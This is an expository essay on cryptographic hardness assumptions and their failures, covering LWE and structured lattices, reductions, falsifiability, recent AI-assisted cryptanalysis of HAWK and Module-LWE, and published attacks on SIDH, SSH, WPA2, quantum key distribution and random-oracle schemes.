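An LWE instance has a modulus q and a secret list s of n numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each sample consists of a random list a, also of n numbers, and a number b. The number b is computed by multiplying each entry of a by the matching entry of s, adding up the products, adding a small random error e, and taking the remainder on division by q. The search problem is to recover s from the samples, and the decision problem is to distinguish the samples from pairs in which b is random. Regev proved that for suitable q, an efficient solution to either problem gives an efficient solution to the other.

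In a toy instance, let q be 17, let the secret be (5, 3), and let each error be −1, 0 or 1:

| a | Exact value modulo 17 | Error | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 7) | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| (9, 2) | 0 | −1 | 16 |
| (3, 11) | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The attacker sees only the first and last columns. Without errors, solving the first two rows by school algebra would give (5, 3). With the errors, the same algebra gives (7, 2), which fits those two rows exactly but gives 9 in the third, where b is 14. The attacker could instead guess the errors. Each error has three possible values, so the first two rows give nine candidates, and only (5, 3) comes within 1 of b in the third row. With 500 unknowns there would be 3^500 candidates, or about 2^792. Better attacks are known, but even the best take time exponential in n on well-chosen generic instances.

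The three samples can also serve as a public key. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds a random selection of the samples. Adding the first and third, for example, gives (7, 1) and 5 modulo 17. If the bit is 1, the sender also adds 8, about half of 17, to the last number to get 13. The receiver combines (7, 1) with the secret to get 7 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 38, which is 4 modulo 17, and subtracts that from 13 to get 9. This is much closer to 8 than to 0, so the bit was 1. Real keys have so many samples that nobody can feasibly work out which ones the sender added.

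The hardness of LWE depends heavily on the size of the errors and the number of samples. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge showed in 2011 how to exploit errors as small as those in the toy example. Since −1, 0 and 1 all satisfy e³ = e, each sample gives an exact cubic equation in the secret. With enough samples, the attacker can treat each product of unknowns as a new unknown and solve the equations as a linear system. For 500 unknowns this takes about 21 million samples, so a scheme that uses tiny errors must not give out that many.

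### From the hardest lattices to random ones

Keys are random, so a scheme needs random instances of its underlying problem to be hard. Most hardness results in complexity theory concern only the worst instances. Regev's main theorem connects worst-case hardness to the hardness of random instances for LWE.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, consisting of all the whole-number combinations of n given vectors. Finding short vectors in a lattice is believed to be very hard when n is in the hundreds. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in every n-dimensional lattice, including the hardest. "Fairly short" means longer than the shortest possible by at most a factor that grows polynomially with n.

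We can check one part of the argument on the toy example. Suppose a solver works for only one secret in a hundred. The attacker picks a random list t, such as (2, 9), combines it with each a as if t were the secret, and adds the result to b. In the first sample, this adds 4 × 2 + 7 × 9 = 71 to 8, giving 79, which leaves a remainder of 11. The result is a sample for the secret (5, 3) + (2, 9) = (7, 12), with the same error as before. By repeating this with new random lists, the attacker reaches a secret the solver can handle after about a hundred tries on average, then subtracts t to recover the original secret. So no choice of secret is much safer than a random one.

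Getting from an arbitrary lattice to random LWE samples takes more work. The procedure begins with many random lattice points spread over a huge region, which are easy to produce, and then repeats two steps:

1. It takes a point lying close to the dual lattice, a companion grid whose vectors have whole-number products with those of the original. Multiplying this point by each of the random lattice points gives a whole number plus a small error. These products form LWE samples, in which the coordinates of the random lattice point serve as a and those of the nearest dual point serve as s. The LWE solver can therefore find the nearest dual point.
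2. A quantum computation uses the ability to find nearest dual points to produce a new set of random lattice points, spread at most half as widely as before.

After enough rounds the points are close to the origin, which makes them short vectors.

The theorem is strong evidence that LWE has no hidden weakness of its own, but it does not show that LWE is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. Nobody has shown that finding short vectors is NP-hard with approximation factors as large as Regev's, and complexity theorists have good reasons to think it isn't. The theorem is also of little direct use for real keys. For 512 unknowns, it requires errors with a standard deviation of about 18. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, has 512 unknowns, but its errors have a standard deviation of about 1.2. Its designers chose their parameters by estimating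 how much computation the best known attacks would need.

### Structured lattices

ML-KEM also differs from Regev's problem, plain LWE, in that the numbers in its lists a are not all independent. Using independent numbers, as plain LWE does, makes keys large. The smallest version of FrodoKEM, which uses plain LWE, has a public key of 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM-512.

Ring-LWE saves space by getting several equations from one list of numbers. It treats the list (4, 7) as the polynomial 4 + 7x and the secret (5, 3) as 5 + 3x, and multiplies them under the rule x² = −1. The product is −1 + 47x, or 16 + 13x modulo 17. Its two coefficients give two equations in the secret, one with multipliers (4, −7) and the other with (7, 4). In plain LWE the second pair would be random, but here it is the first pair rearranged with a change of sign. In a ring of degree 256, where x^256 =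 −1, one list of 256 numbers yields 256 equations. Module-LWE combines several such polynomials, whose number is called the rank. ML-KEM keeps the degree at 256 and uses ranks of 2, 3 and 4 for its three security levels.

Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Regev proved a worst-case theorem for Ring-LWE in 2010, and Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé later proved one for Module-LWE. In both theorems, "worst case" means only the hardest lattice with the same algebraic structure. If someone found a fast way to solve the underlying problems on all structured lattices, the theorems would still be true but would no longer guarantee any hardness, while plain LWE might be unaffected.

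People have assumed that structured lattices are as hard as generic ones because the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA both depend on Module-LWE, a structured lattice problem. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a problem less likely to be solved by a clever algorithm, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. His worry now looks reasonable, since in November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure, though in its current form the algorithm is far too slow to threaten either standard.

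### Ranking assumptions

Plain LWE is a safer assumption than Ring-LWE mainly because Ring-LWE has extra algebraic structure that an attacker might exploit. Reductions give some pairs of assumptions a stricter order. If every solution to problem A also yields a solution to problem B, assuming that A is hard is the weaker and safer assumption. For example, anyone who can factor can invert RSA, but nobody knows whether the reverse holds, so a proof from factoring gives a stronger guarantee than an equally tight proof from RSA. Factoring and LWE can't be ordered this way because no reduction is known in either direction.

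Moni Naor proposed a different test in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), asking how someone would show that an assumption is false. Naor calls an assumption falsifiable if a referee can publish a random challenge that people can solve only if the assumption fails, and can check the answer efficiently. He grades assumptions by how little computation the checking takes. Factoring does very well because the referee publishes a product and multiplies the proposed factors. The search form of LWE also does very well. In the toy example, the referee would check that (5, 3) leaves errors no larger than 1.

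Some assumptions fail this test. One is the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, which Damgård introduced in 1991. Given g and g^x, anyone can pick a number r and output the pair g^r and (g^x)^r. The assumption is that this is the only feasible way to produce such a pair, so for any program that outputs one, there is another program that extracts r from its workings. To refute this, someone would have to exhibit a program and prove that no extractor for it exists. Posing a challenge and checking the answer could not settle that, so a false assumption of this kind could go undetected for a long time.

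In *Cryptographic Assumptions: A Position Paper* (2016), Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai consider falsifiability too lenient a requirement. "This scheme is secure" is itself falsifiable, because a referee can run the security game as a challenge. A designer could therefore pass Naor's test by assuming that the scheme is secure, which makes the proof one line long. They object that many recent papers used assumptions so closely tied to one scheme that trusting the assumption was little different from trusting the scheme. They argue that assumptions should be independent of the constructions that use them, and they favour two simple forms: no efficient algorithm can solve random instances of a search problem whose answers are easy to check, or no efficient algorithm can tell two distributions apart. Factoring, Diffie-Hellman and LWE all qualify.

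These criteria help to exclude bad assumptions, but they don't measure how hard anyone has tried to break the good ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) treats failed attempts as evidence. Anthropic had reported no improved attacks on mainstream cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices, and the assessment counts this in favour of those systems. It also urges AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. That seems right, because a failed attack adds little support for an assumption if nobody else hears about it.

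### Attacks that exist but that nobody can write down

All of this treats "no efficient algorithm solves the problem" as the right assumption, but that statement is sometimes plainly false even though everyone is confident that no attacker can solve the problem.

Phillip Rogaway examined such a case in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006). SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns an input of almost any length into 256 bits. There are more possible inputs than outputs, so two different inputs, x and x′, must have the same hash, which cryptographers call a collision. A two-line program that prints x and x′ therefore exists, and it finds a collision in microseconds. So the claim that no efficient algorithm finds collisions in SHA-256 is false, although nobody knows which x and x′ the program should print.

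Textbooks avoid the problem by picking a hash function at random from a large family after the attacker's program has been fixed, since one short program can't contain a collision for every function in the family. But in practice people use one fixed function. In Rogaway's form of the theorem, the prover gives an explicit procedure that turns any attack on the scheme into a collision, instead of assuming that no collision-finder exists. Anyone who knows how to break the scheme then also knows how to find a collision, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody knows how to do that.

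Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange found a similar difficulty with concrete security in *Non-uniform Cracks in the Concrete* (2013). One of their examples is P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve group with about 2^256 members. Computing a discrete logarithm there, which means recovering x from g^x, takes about 2^128 steps without precomputation. But there is also a program that needs only about 2^85. It contains a table of roughly 2^85 group members with their logarithms, and it moves from its target through the group by a fixed rule until it reaches a member in the table. Building the table would take about 2^170 steps, far more than the ordinary attack. The usual definition counts only the steps taken to run the finished program, so by that definition P-256 does not have 128-bit security.

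Bernstein and Lange stress that these attacks pose no risk to users. They object that the set of algorithms that run within a given time is a poor model of what an attacker can do. The repairs they consider include taking into account the hardware that stores a large table, and counting only attacks that someone can construct. Koblitz and Menezes raise a related objection to proofs that themselves depend on algorithms nobody can construct, calling their practical meaning highly problematic. If a solver exists but nobody can write it down, a successful attack need not give anyone a way to solve the hard problem.

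Read literally, "every attacker in class C" includes the two-line collision program and the program with the giant table, which makes some standard assumptions false. To make them true, cryptographers have to restrict C to programs that an attacker could actually obtain. The assumptions then depend on who the attacker is and what that attacker knows.

Precomputation shows how this can matter in practice. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues spent a week preparing tables for one 512-bit prime that many web servers shared. They could then compute any discrete logarithm modulo that prime in about a minute. Adrian's team had this program running while it was still as hypothetical to a server's operator as the P-256 table is today.

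An attacker may also know a better method. Rogaway's theorem still applies, since the attack would yield a collision, but only the attacker would see that collision. Defenders know only that they and published researchers don't know how to solve the problem. IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, by 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it about sixteen years later. Anthropic shared the lattice results with several members of CIRG on 16 November 2026 and published them after a much shorter gap of two weeks. During those two weeks, anyone judging Module-LWE by the published literature was relying on an estimate of its long-run quantum security that a few people already knew to be too high.

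## How hardness assumptions fail and what the reduction is then worth

A reduction is still a valid theorem after its hardness assumption turns out to be false, but it no longer gives a reason to trust the scheme. The scheme may still be secure, because the reduction only shows that an attack on the scheme can be turned into a solution to the problem. There isn't always a separate argument showing that a solution to the problem leads to an attack.

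For example, suppose the ElGamal scheme used all 22 nonzero remainders modulo 23, which are the powers of 5, instead of the eleven powers of 2. As in Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 example, the squares are the even powers, and they are easy to recognise. Anyone who sees g^x and g^y can therefore tell whether g^(xy) is a square, because it is one unless x and y are both odd. An attacker can check whether the third element of a triple matches this prediction. A genuine triple always matches and a random one matches half the time, which gives the attacker an advantage of 1/2 however large the prime is. The decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption is therefore false for groups of this kind.

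An attacker can now win the ElGamal game every time by submitting one square and one non-square, so the original reduction is worthless in these groups. But the attacker learns only one bit about the message, and no published method computes the mask g^(xy) when the prime is large. This attack does not break the variant that masks the message with a hash of g^(xy), which may still be secure. That variant needs a new and looser proof, which treats the hash as a random oracle and assumes only that nobody can compute g^(xy).

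### SIDH

Supersingular isogeny Diffie-Hellman (SIDH) lost all of its security. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed it in 2011 as a way for two people to agree on a key that even a quantum computer could not recover. It uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding them, and isogenies, which are maps from one curve to another that respect the addition. At the smallest size submitted to NIST, Bob's private key is a walk of 137 short isogenies with three choices at each step, so there are about 3^137, or 2^217, possible keys. He publishes the curve where his walk ends. So that Alice can combine his walk with hers, he also publishes where the combined map of his walk sends two agreed points.

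The assumption was that nobody could recover the walk from this information. The best general method searches from both ends towards the middle, which takes about 2^108 steps and a huge amount of memory.

In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found that the two extra points give the walk away. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997 about surfaces made from two elliptic curves. In outline, the attacker does the following:

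1. Guess the next part of Bob's walk.
2. Use the guess and the two published points to construct a map that starts from a surface made of two curves.
3. Look at the surface where the map ends. If the guess was right, this surface also splits into two curves. If it was wrong, it almost certainly doesn't.

An attacker who can check the walk piece by piece needs only a few hundred tests, like a thief opening a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. SIKE, the encryption scheme built on SIDH, had entered the fourth round of NIST's competition less than a month before the attack. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), an hour on a laptop was enough to break it completely. Damien Robert soon showed that a version of the attack runs in polynomial time from any starting curve, so longer keys would not have made SIKE secure.

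The reduction behind SIKE contained no error. It showed that breaking SIKE meant solving the SIDH problem, and Castryck and Decru solved it. Afterwards, the proof helped people work out which other schemes were in danger. Any scheme that relied on the same problem was broken too. SQIsign, a signature scheme, relies on the difficulty of finding a map between two curves without the help of extra points, and the attack does not apply to that problem.

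An early warning came in 2017, when Christophe Petit used the extra points to attack unusual versions of SIDH in which one person's walk was much longer than the other's. Nobody used those versions, and SIDH itself seemed safe for another five years.

### HAWK

HAWK, a signature scheme that had reached the third round of a later NIST competition, relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to recognise an ordinary grid from an awkward description. In two dimensions, for example, every point with whole-number coordinates is a whole-number combination of the vectors (2, 1) and (3, 2). Suppose the signer keeps these vectors secret and publishes only their squared lengths, 5 and 13, and their dot product, 8. To recover the secret, the attacker looks for whole-number combinations of length 1. Twice the first vector minus the second has squared length 4 × 5 − 4 × 8 + 13 = 1, and is the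 vector (1, 0). This search is easy in two dimensions, but even HAWK-256, the smallest version, uses 512 dimensions.

HAWK's grids also have algebraic structure, which keeps its keys small. Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden recount in *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP* that HAWK's designers introduced this structured problem in 2022 to build the scheme. Other researchers found a fast attack in 2024, but only for number systems that cryptographers don't use. So the assumption was new and closely tied to one scheme, which is what Goldwasser and Kalai had warned against.

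In July 2026 Anthropic announced a better attack that one of its researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. The attack uses a previously unexploited symmetry of HAWK's lattice, called a nontrivial automorphism. A symmetry rearranges the points of a grid but leaves the grid as a whole unchanged, as swapping the two axes does. Earlier work had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would give an attack, but had left open whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice.

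An attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, and its code runs in a few hours. HAWK-256 is a small version meant as a challenge to attackers, and the larger versions are still impractical to attack. The attack takes exponential time, so it isn't a complete break like the one on SIDH. HAWK's designers could restore its intended strength by doubling the key size, but Anthropic notes that this would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

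HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, guided by a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. One of the model's agents rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The assumption about HAWK's key sizes had been wrong throughout both reviews, and the reviewers' failure to find the symmetry was weaker evidence for that assumption than it had seemed.

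### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

HAWK lost practical security although every known attack on it still takes exponential time. With the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the reverse happened.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT. An instance is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets them all. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, and cleverer methods need roughly 1.31^n. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that exponential time is unavoidable, meaning that for some fixed number δ above zero, no algorithm solves every instance in fewer than 2^(δn) steps. Researchers then proved many results of the form "if ETH holds, no algorithm solves this other problem faster than some stated bound".

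The algorithm that OpenAI's model found in October 2026 counts the solutions to such instances in subexponential time. The conditional results are still valid implications, but their premise is false, so they no longer rule out any algorithm.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm improves on trying every setting of the variables. The algorithm in the main text needs at least 2^(10^10) variables. A refined version in an appendix still tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store an input on which the algorithm saves any work. Szeider also checked the theorem that OpenAI had verified by machine and found it correct for a weaker bound that is still subexponential.

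Both facts would be true if the best algorithm took 2^(n/r) steps, where r is 1 for every input below Szeider's threshold and then grows slowly without limit. For any δ > 0, the running time eventually falls below 2^(δn), which is enough for a refutation. An input with a thousand variables is below the threshold, so it would still take 2^1000 steps.

A cryptosystem can remain usable despite subexponential attacks, even practical ones. The best published methods for factoring have been subexponential for decades, and RSA users have responded with longer keys. But the refutation already affects other problems too. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use it to run in slightly subexponential time on ordinary computers.

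### Module lattices

The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 is another asymptotic result, but it applies to the kind of problem that protects a good deal of internet traffic. Chrome, Safari and most web servers already use ML-KEM, and Ryan notes that the Signal and iMessage protocols do too.

For a module lattice of degree n and rank k, CIRG gives the running time as n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, this is n^(c log n) for some constant c. This running time is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows with n, but only as fast as log n. The best earlier attacks took time exponential in n.

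With logarithms to base 2, n^(c log n) equals 2^(c(log n)²). At n = 256, the degree in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, log n is 8, so the attack would take 2^(64c) operations. If c were 1, that would be only 2^64. But CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. If we write that whole count as n^(c log n), c must be at least about 16.

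The table below compares this growth with that of a hypothetical older attack that takes 2^(n/2) steps. It assumes c = 16, which favors the new attack.

| Degree n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 |
| 16,384 | 2^8192 | 2^3136 |

In this illustration, the new attack becomes faster than the old one somewhere above degree 4,096, where neither is feasible. But longer keys now add less security. Raising the degree from 4,096 to 16,384 multiplies the old attack's exponent by four but increases the new attack's by only about a third.

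ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by raising the rank instead, which slows the new attack. In an update quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson explains that the attack's running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. He adds that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve this dependence on rank.

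Even the textbook assumption that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves Module-LWE remains unrefuted, because the attack's running time, n^(c log n), eventually exceeds every polynomial. Reductions from that assumption therefore still apply. That offers little reassurance, because people who chose structured lattices expected attacks to take exponential time. Aaronson concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and warned that bad constants very often improve.

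CIRG expects improvements soon, but considers it an open question whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. It recommends that organisations continue moving to post-quantum schemes, because a quantum computer far smaller than this attack requires could break the systems they would otherwise keep using. It also advises them to choose the highest security level each application can support. Some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and therefore for plain LWE.

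NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" about the mathematics of the two standards in the long run (quoted in Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), which I would not call a disagreement with NIST.

 <br>

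## Attacks that cryptographic models left out

An attacker who can do something the security game leaves out may not need to solve the hard problem. Attacks of this kind have broken several widely used systems, years after experts proved them, or parts of them, secure.

### SSH

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote computers over an encrypted connection. SSH divides the data into packets, each of which begins with a 32-bit number giving its length and ends with a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that lets the receiver detect changes. SSH encrypts the length along with the data so that an eavesdropper can't easily see where packets begin.

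Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, found that SSH's encryption failed the standard definition of security. They proposed several small changes and proved that the modified versions were secure even if the attacker could submit altered ciphertexts for decryption. In their security model, the attacker submits a complete ciphertext and receives either the message or a single error symbol.

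A real server can't work that way, because it has to decrypt the length before it knows where the packet ends. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, exploited this in 2009. They attacked the default mode of encryption, called CBC. To decrypt a block in this mode, the receiver runs the cipher backwards on it and combines the result with the preceding ciphertext block, bit by bit, as in the one-time pad. The attack has four steps:

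1. The attacker copies an encrypted block from the connection and sends it again as the start of a new packet.
2. The server decrypts the block and takes its first 32 bits as the packet's length.
3. The attacker sends random data, one block at a time, until the server has as much as it expects, checks the MAC and reports an error. The amount sent reveals the length.
4. The attacker corrects for the change of preceding block and obtains the first 32 bits of the original message block.

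Suppose blocks are four bits long, and the target block contains the message 1100 and originally followed the ciphertext block 0110. Running the cipher backwards on the target block gives 1010, since 1010 combined with 0110 is 1100. The attacker resends the target block just after the ciphertext block 1001. The server combines 1010 with 1001, gets 0011, and waits for three units of data. The attacker counts three units before the error, combines 0011 with 1001 and then with 0110, and recovers the message 1100 without learning anything about the key.

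OpenSSH, which accounted for more than 80% of SSH installations, was harder to attack because it closed the connection as soon as it saw an implausible length. Each attempt had about a one in 262,000 chance of recovering 32 bits. But some programs reconnect automatically and send the same password each time. By choosing the right moments, an attacker could recover 32 bits of such a password with at most 16,400 connections. Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times in tests on an unmodified server, but they saw the 32-bit attack succeed only after they weakened the length check, so the danger to most users was modest.

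One of the modified versions that Bellare's team had proved secure would also have been vulnerable to the attack if someone had added that version to OpenSSH in the obvious way. The team knew that decryption could fail for different reasons, but their model gave the attacker the same symbol for every failure and had no length field.

Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, built a model that includes the attack. Their attacker can deliver a ciphertext in pieces of any size and sees different errors for a bad length, a bad MAC and bad padding. They proved that SSH is secure in this model if it uses counter mode, which encrypts data by combining it with a generated keystream. The attacker's advantage is at most twice the chance of forging a MAC, plus small multiples of the advantages in distinguishing the cipher and the MAC from random functions.

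Bellare's team had already proved counter mode secure in 2002, and counter mode resisted the 2009 attack. But the 2002 theorem didn't cover that attack, because it assumed attackers couldn't send partial packets. The new theorem does cover it, but is specific to OpenSSH's length checks.

### Wi-Fi

WPA2, for many years the standard protection for Wi-Fi, has two main parts. A client such as a phone first agrees on a fresh key with the access point in a four-message handshake. An encryption protocol then uses the key and a packet counter to generate a new keystream for each packet.

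In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that the handshake gives the two parties a secret key even if an attacker alters and replays messages. Other cryptographers had proved the encryption secure as long as no counter value is used twice with the same key. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that nobody had found an attack in more than a decade, apart from guessing the password.

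Mathy Vanhoef found one while rereading some OpenBSD code that he had already read many times. He noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. He and Frank Piessens worked out how to make that happen:

1. The client receives the third handshake message, installs the key, sets its packet counter to zero and sends the fourth message as confirmation.
2. The attacker blocks the confirmation, and the client begins sending encrypted data.
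3. The access point assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The client installs the same key again and resets the counter to zero. Its next packets use the same keystreams as its earlier ones.

As with the duplicated Soviet pads, an attacker who knows one of two messages encrypted with the same keystream can read the other. Radio noise can also cause keystream reuse without an attacker, if it drowns out the confirmation.

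The attack doesn't reveal the key, so the handshake theorem is still true. The encryption theorem is also true, but the client violated its condition. The cryptographer Matthew Green observes in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had examined the handshake and the encryption closely, but apparently nobody had done the same for the two combined. He also blames the IEEE, which publishes the standard, for making its documents hard for researchers to get.

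*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identified three simplifications in the 2005 proof, each enough on its own to hide the attack. The model didn't include the properties of the encryption. It left out every packet counter except the one for group messages, and assumed this one only goes up. It also treated the handshake as a sequence of steps that only moves forward, although the standard lets the client go back and process the third message again.

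Repairing WPA2 by informal reasoning didn't work well. The IEEE adopted a countermeasure, but Vanhoef and Piessens showed how to get around it in *Release the Kraken* in 2018. Cremers and colleagues then modelled the handshakes, sleep mode, counters and encryption together, and analysed them with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs and attacks. They deliberately made the harsh assumption that the attacker gets the whole key if any counter value repeats. Without countermeasures, the model reproduces the 2017 attack. With two of the countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, the keys provably stay secret in the model, and the proof uses about 70 intermediate results. The main countermeasure prevents a client from resetting the counter of a key it is already using.

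The proof didn't cover the rest of the Wi-Fi standard. *Fragment and Forge* (Vanhoef, 2021) described three design flaws in how Wi-Fi splits and combines packets, which affected every protected network back to 1997. For example, one bit in each packet's header indicates whether the contents are several smaller packets. The standard didn't require devices to authenticate that bit, so an attacker could flip it and make the receiver misread a packet whose encryption was intact.

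### Quantum key distribution

The SSH and Wi-Fi proofs assume that the attacker has limited computing power. Proofs for quantum key distribution don't need that assumption or any hardness assumption.

In the protocol that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed in 1984, Alice sends Bob single photons, each carrying a random bit. For each bit, she picks at random between two ways of encoding it, called bases. Bob also picks a basis at random for each photon. If it matches Alice's, he reads her bit, and if it doesn't, he gets a random one. Afterwards they announce their bases publicly and keep only the bits for which the bases matched.

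An eavesdropper, Eve, has to measure the photons without knowing the bases. She guesses wrong half the time, and when she does, the replacement photon she sends gives Bob the wrong bit half the time. So a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob keep will disagree. If they compare 100 of them, the chance of finding no disagreement is 0.75^100, or about one in three trillion.

Dominic Mayers in the 1990s, and Peter Shor and John Preskill in 2000, proved that no attack allowed by quantum mechanics succeeds, however subtle it is and however much computing power Eve has. If the error rate is below about 11%, Alice and Bob can distil a shorter key about which Eve knows almost nothing. They must authenticate their public messages, which they can do with a short shared key and no hardness assumption, and their equipment must behave as the model describes.

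In 2010 Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues showed that the detectors in two commercial quantum key distribution systems, made by ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies, did not always behave as the security proofs assumed. The detectors should click when a single photon arrives. Under steady bright light they stop detecting single photons and act as ordinary light meters, which click only if a pulse is stronger than a certain threshold.

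Eve can use this to control Bob's results. She blinds his detectors, measures Alice's photons in random bases, and sends Bob a bright pulse encoding each result, just above the threshold. If Bob chooses the same basis as Eve, all the light reaches one detector, which clicks. If he chooses the other basis, the light splits equally between two detectors and neither clicks.

| Bob's basis | Eve sends a single photon | Eve sends a bright pulse to blinded detectors |
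|---|---|---|
| Same as Eve's | Bob gets Eve's bit | Bob gets Eve's bit |
| Different from Eve's | Bob gets a random bit | Bob gets nothing |

The random bits in the middle column would have exposed Eve. With the bright pulses, Bob has a bit only where Eve has the same one, so her measurements cause no errors. He misses half the pulses, but these systems normally lose most of their photons, so Eve can match the usual detection rate. In 2011 Ilja Gerhardt and colleagues carried out a full attack of this type on a research system with 290 metres of installed fibre in Singapore and obtained the entire secret key.

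Bob can watch for bright light, but this repair deals only with known attacks. In 2012 Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed a more thorough one, in which Alice and Bob both send photons to a station between them that measures the photons together and announces the results. Their proof holds even if Eve owns the station, so security doesn't depend on how its detectors respond to bright light. Alice and Bob still have to trust their light sources.

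### Random oracles

Bellare and Rogaway's security proof for full-domain hash relies on a different kind of simplification, the random oracle model, which they introduced in 1993. They knew that no real hash function behaves as the model requires. In the model, anyone can submit an input x to a public function R and receive R(x). The values of R are random and independent of one another, and nobody has any information about R(x) until somebody submits x.

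The security proof for full-domain hash uses the random oracle model, in which the attacker must query an oracle for every hash value. The solver in the proof can therefore see the attacker's queries and include its target among the answers. A real hash function such as SHA-256 is a short public program with fixed outputs, so an attacker can run it in private and study its code. Damgård concludes that a proof in the random oracle model guarantees security at most against attacks that treat the hash function as a black box.

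Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in 1998 that other attacks can be fatal. In outline, they took a secure signature scheme and gave the signer an extra instruction. Before signing a message m, the signer runs m as a computer program, with m itself as the input, and compares the output with the hash of m. If they match, the signer reveals the private key. Otherwise the signer signs m as usual.

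With a random oracle, this instruction is harmless. R(m) is a random 256-bit value that the program has no way of predicting, so each message has a chance of 2^-256 of triggering the leak. Even an attacker who tries 2^80 messages succeeds with probability of only about 2^-176. But if the signer uses SHA-256, the attacker submits the code of SHA-256 as the message. Run on any input, that program outputs the input's hash, so the signer reveals the key. Changing the hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can submit the new function's code instead. (The published construction needs further machinery to limit the signer's running time.)

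Nobody would build such a signer, and defenders of the model replied that sensible schemes should be fine. Damgård doubts this because of a much more natural scheme that Jesper Buus Nielsen studied in 2002. The sender picks a random r, encrypts it with the receiver's public key, and also sends the message combined with R(r). Suppose an attacker records all the traffic on a network and then breaks into some of the computers, choosing each target based on what the earlier ones revealed. The standard way to prove that the attacker learns nothing about the other computers' messages is to produce fake ciphertexts first and later make each one decrypt to whatever message is needed. This is easy with a random oracle, because the prover can choose R(r) at the end. Any real function fixes R(r) from the start, and Nielsen proved that no scheme of this kind can then meet the security definition. His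 result rules out the proof, but it doesn't give an attacker a way to read anyone's messages.

### Proofs of false statements

The random oracle model also supports a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986 and that has become important for blockchains. A company may want to convince others that a long computation gave a certain result without making them repeat it. In one family of protocols, the company, called the prover, first commits to the values in the computation, represented as polynomials. The verifier then picks a random number r and checks the prover's claims about the polynomials at r.

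The check works because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree is about 1,000 and there are 2^128 possible values of r, a false claim passes with probability about 2^-118. But the prover must not know r in advance. A prover who knew r could add x − r to the correct polynomial and get a false one that passes, since x − r is zero at r.

Fiat and Shamir removed the need for a live verifier. The prover computes r by hashing everything sent so far, and anyone can check the finished proof later. If the hash is a random oracle, a cheating prover can only change something, hash again and hope for an r that makes the false proof pass. In this example, 2^60 attempts would succeed with probability about 2^-58.

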